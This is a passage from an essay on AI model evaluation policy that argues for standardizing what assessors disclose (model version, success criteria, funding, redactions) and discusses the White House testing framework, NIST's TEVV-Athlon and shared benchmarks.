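Many disputes would continue even if everyone shared the same definitions. One such dispute is over access to documents about the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government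 in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement.

Shared definitions wouldn't settle disagreements about priorities either. A working group could agree that "harm" includes both biased hiring and engineered pandemics, but an assessor with three weeks to test an unreleased model would still have to choose which to focus on.

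The working group would still disagree about money. If it defined "independent" as unpaid, Apollo, which usually charges developers, would lose the label. If it allowed payment, METR's stricter policy would lose much of its value as a signal. Before writing the definition, the members would have to settle the original disagreement about how far fees corrupt judgement.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't expect shared definitions to resolve the disagreement on their own. They also proposed a secure computing centre to provide access to models. If developers agreed to put their models there, the centre might do more than any list of terms to settle arguments about what is inside a model.

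### Standardizing what assessors disclose

The best reply to these objections is to stop asking everyone to use the same words or methods, and ask them to report the same facts. Readers who disagree about the meaning of "independent" will still understand "the developer paid us $500,000". A standard report could state:

- which version of the model the assessors tested, with which tools and safeguards;
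- what they counted as a success, how many tries they allowed and how they treated refusals;
- who paid them, and what other ties they had to the developer or its rivals;
- what they asked to see but didn't get, and what the developer removed from the report.

Parts of this already exist. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest and redactions, and Evaluation Cards cover test settings. In its outline, NIST also wants evaluators to explain what they couldn't measure and why they chose one approach over another.

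Such a report would have helped in several cases where shared definitions wouldn't. Readers of the first FrontierMath results would have known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and readers of Anthropic's survey would have seen that the lowest answer choice covered everything up to 50%. Disclosure couldn't have ended the argument about COMPAS, because both sides already had the same data.

However, the form has to collect facts. A box marked "Independent: yes or no" would bring back the confusion the form was meant to avoid, and the "third party" label on Evaluation Cards has some of the same weakness.

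Leaving methods free makes results hard to compare. If Heron's developer uses one cybersecurity test and its rival uses another, a buyer can't tell which model is more dangerous, even from two perfect reports. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs the AI company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public, standardized testing tools and consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. NIST has lately moved in the other direction with its TEVV-Athlon framework, which helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

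Taylor is right that some decisions need a common test. A regulator that wants to compare ten models' ability to break into computers should give all ten the same tasks. But developers can train their models on a public test, and no single test would suit both that regulator and a hospital. Assessors could run a shared test for each decision that requires a comparison, then add their own. They would need to disclose their settings for both kinds, since even a common test gives different scores under different settings.

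AISI reports that the Canadian institute, in a post for the Network, argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding material such as biological test questions and ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Evaluators would seldom need to withhold the number of tries or the source of funding.

A bigger problem is that voluntary disclosure hasn't worked well. The settings missing from nearly all published results are mostly short entries that take little effort to record, such as a temperature or a length limit. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the work further by using software to collect published information, but it can't collect settings that developers never published. They are also talking to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute about the cards.

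Somebody with power over developers may therefore have to require them to publish their test settings. Large buyers could refuse to consider scores reported without them. The Network notes that Europe's Code of Practice already requires signatories to show that others could reproduce their model evaluations. These developers should therefore have the settings on file. If they included the settings that are safe to publish in any summary they release, outsiders could compare the results, and no developer would have to change its tests or vocabulary.
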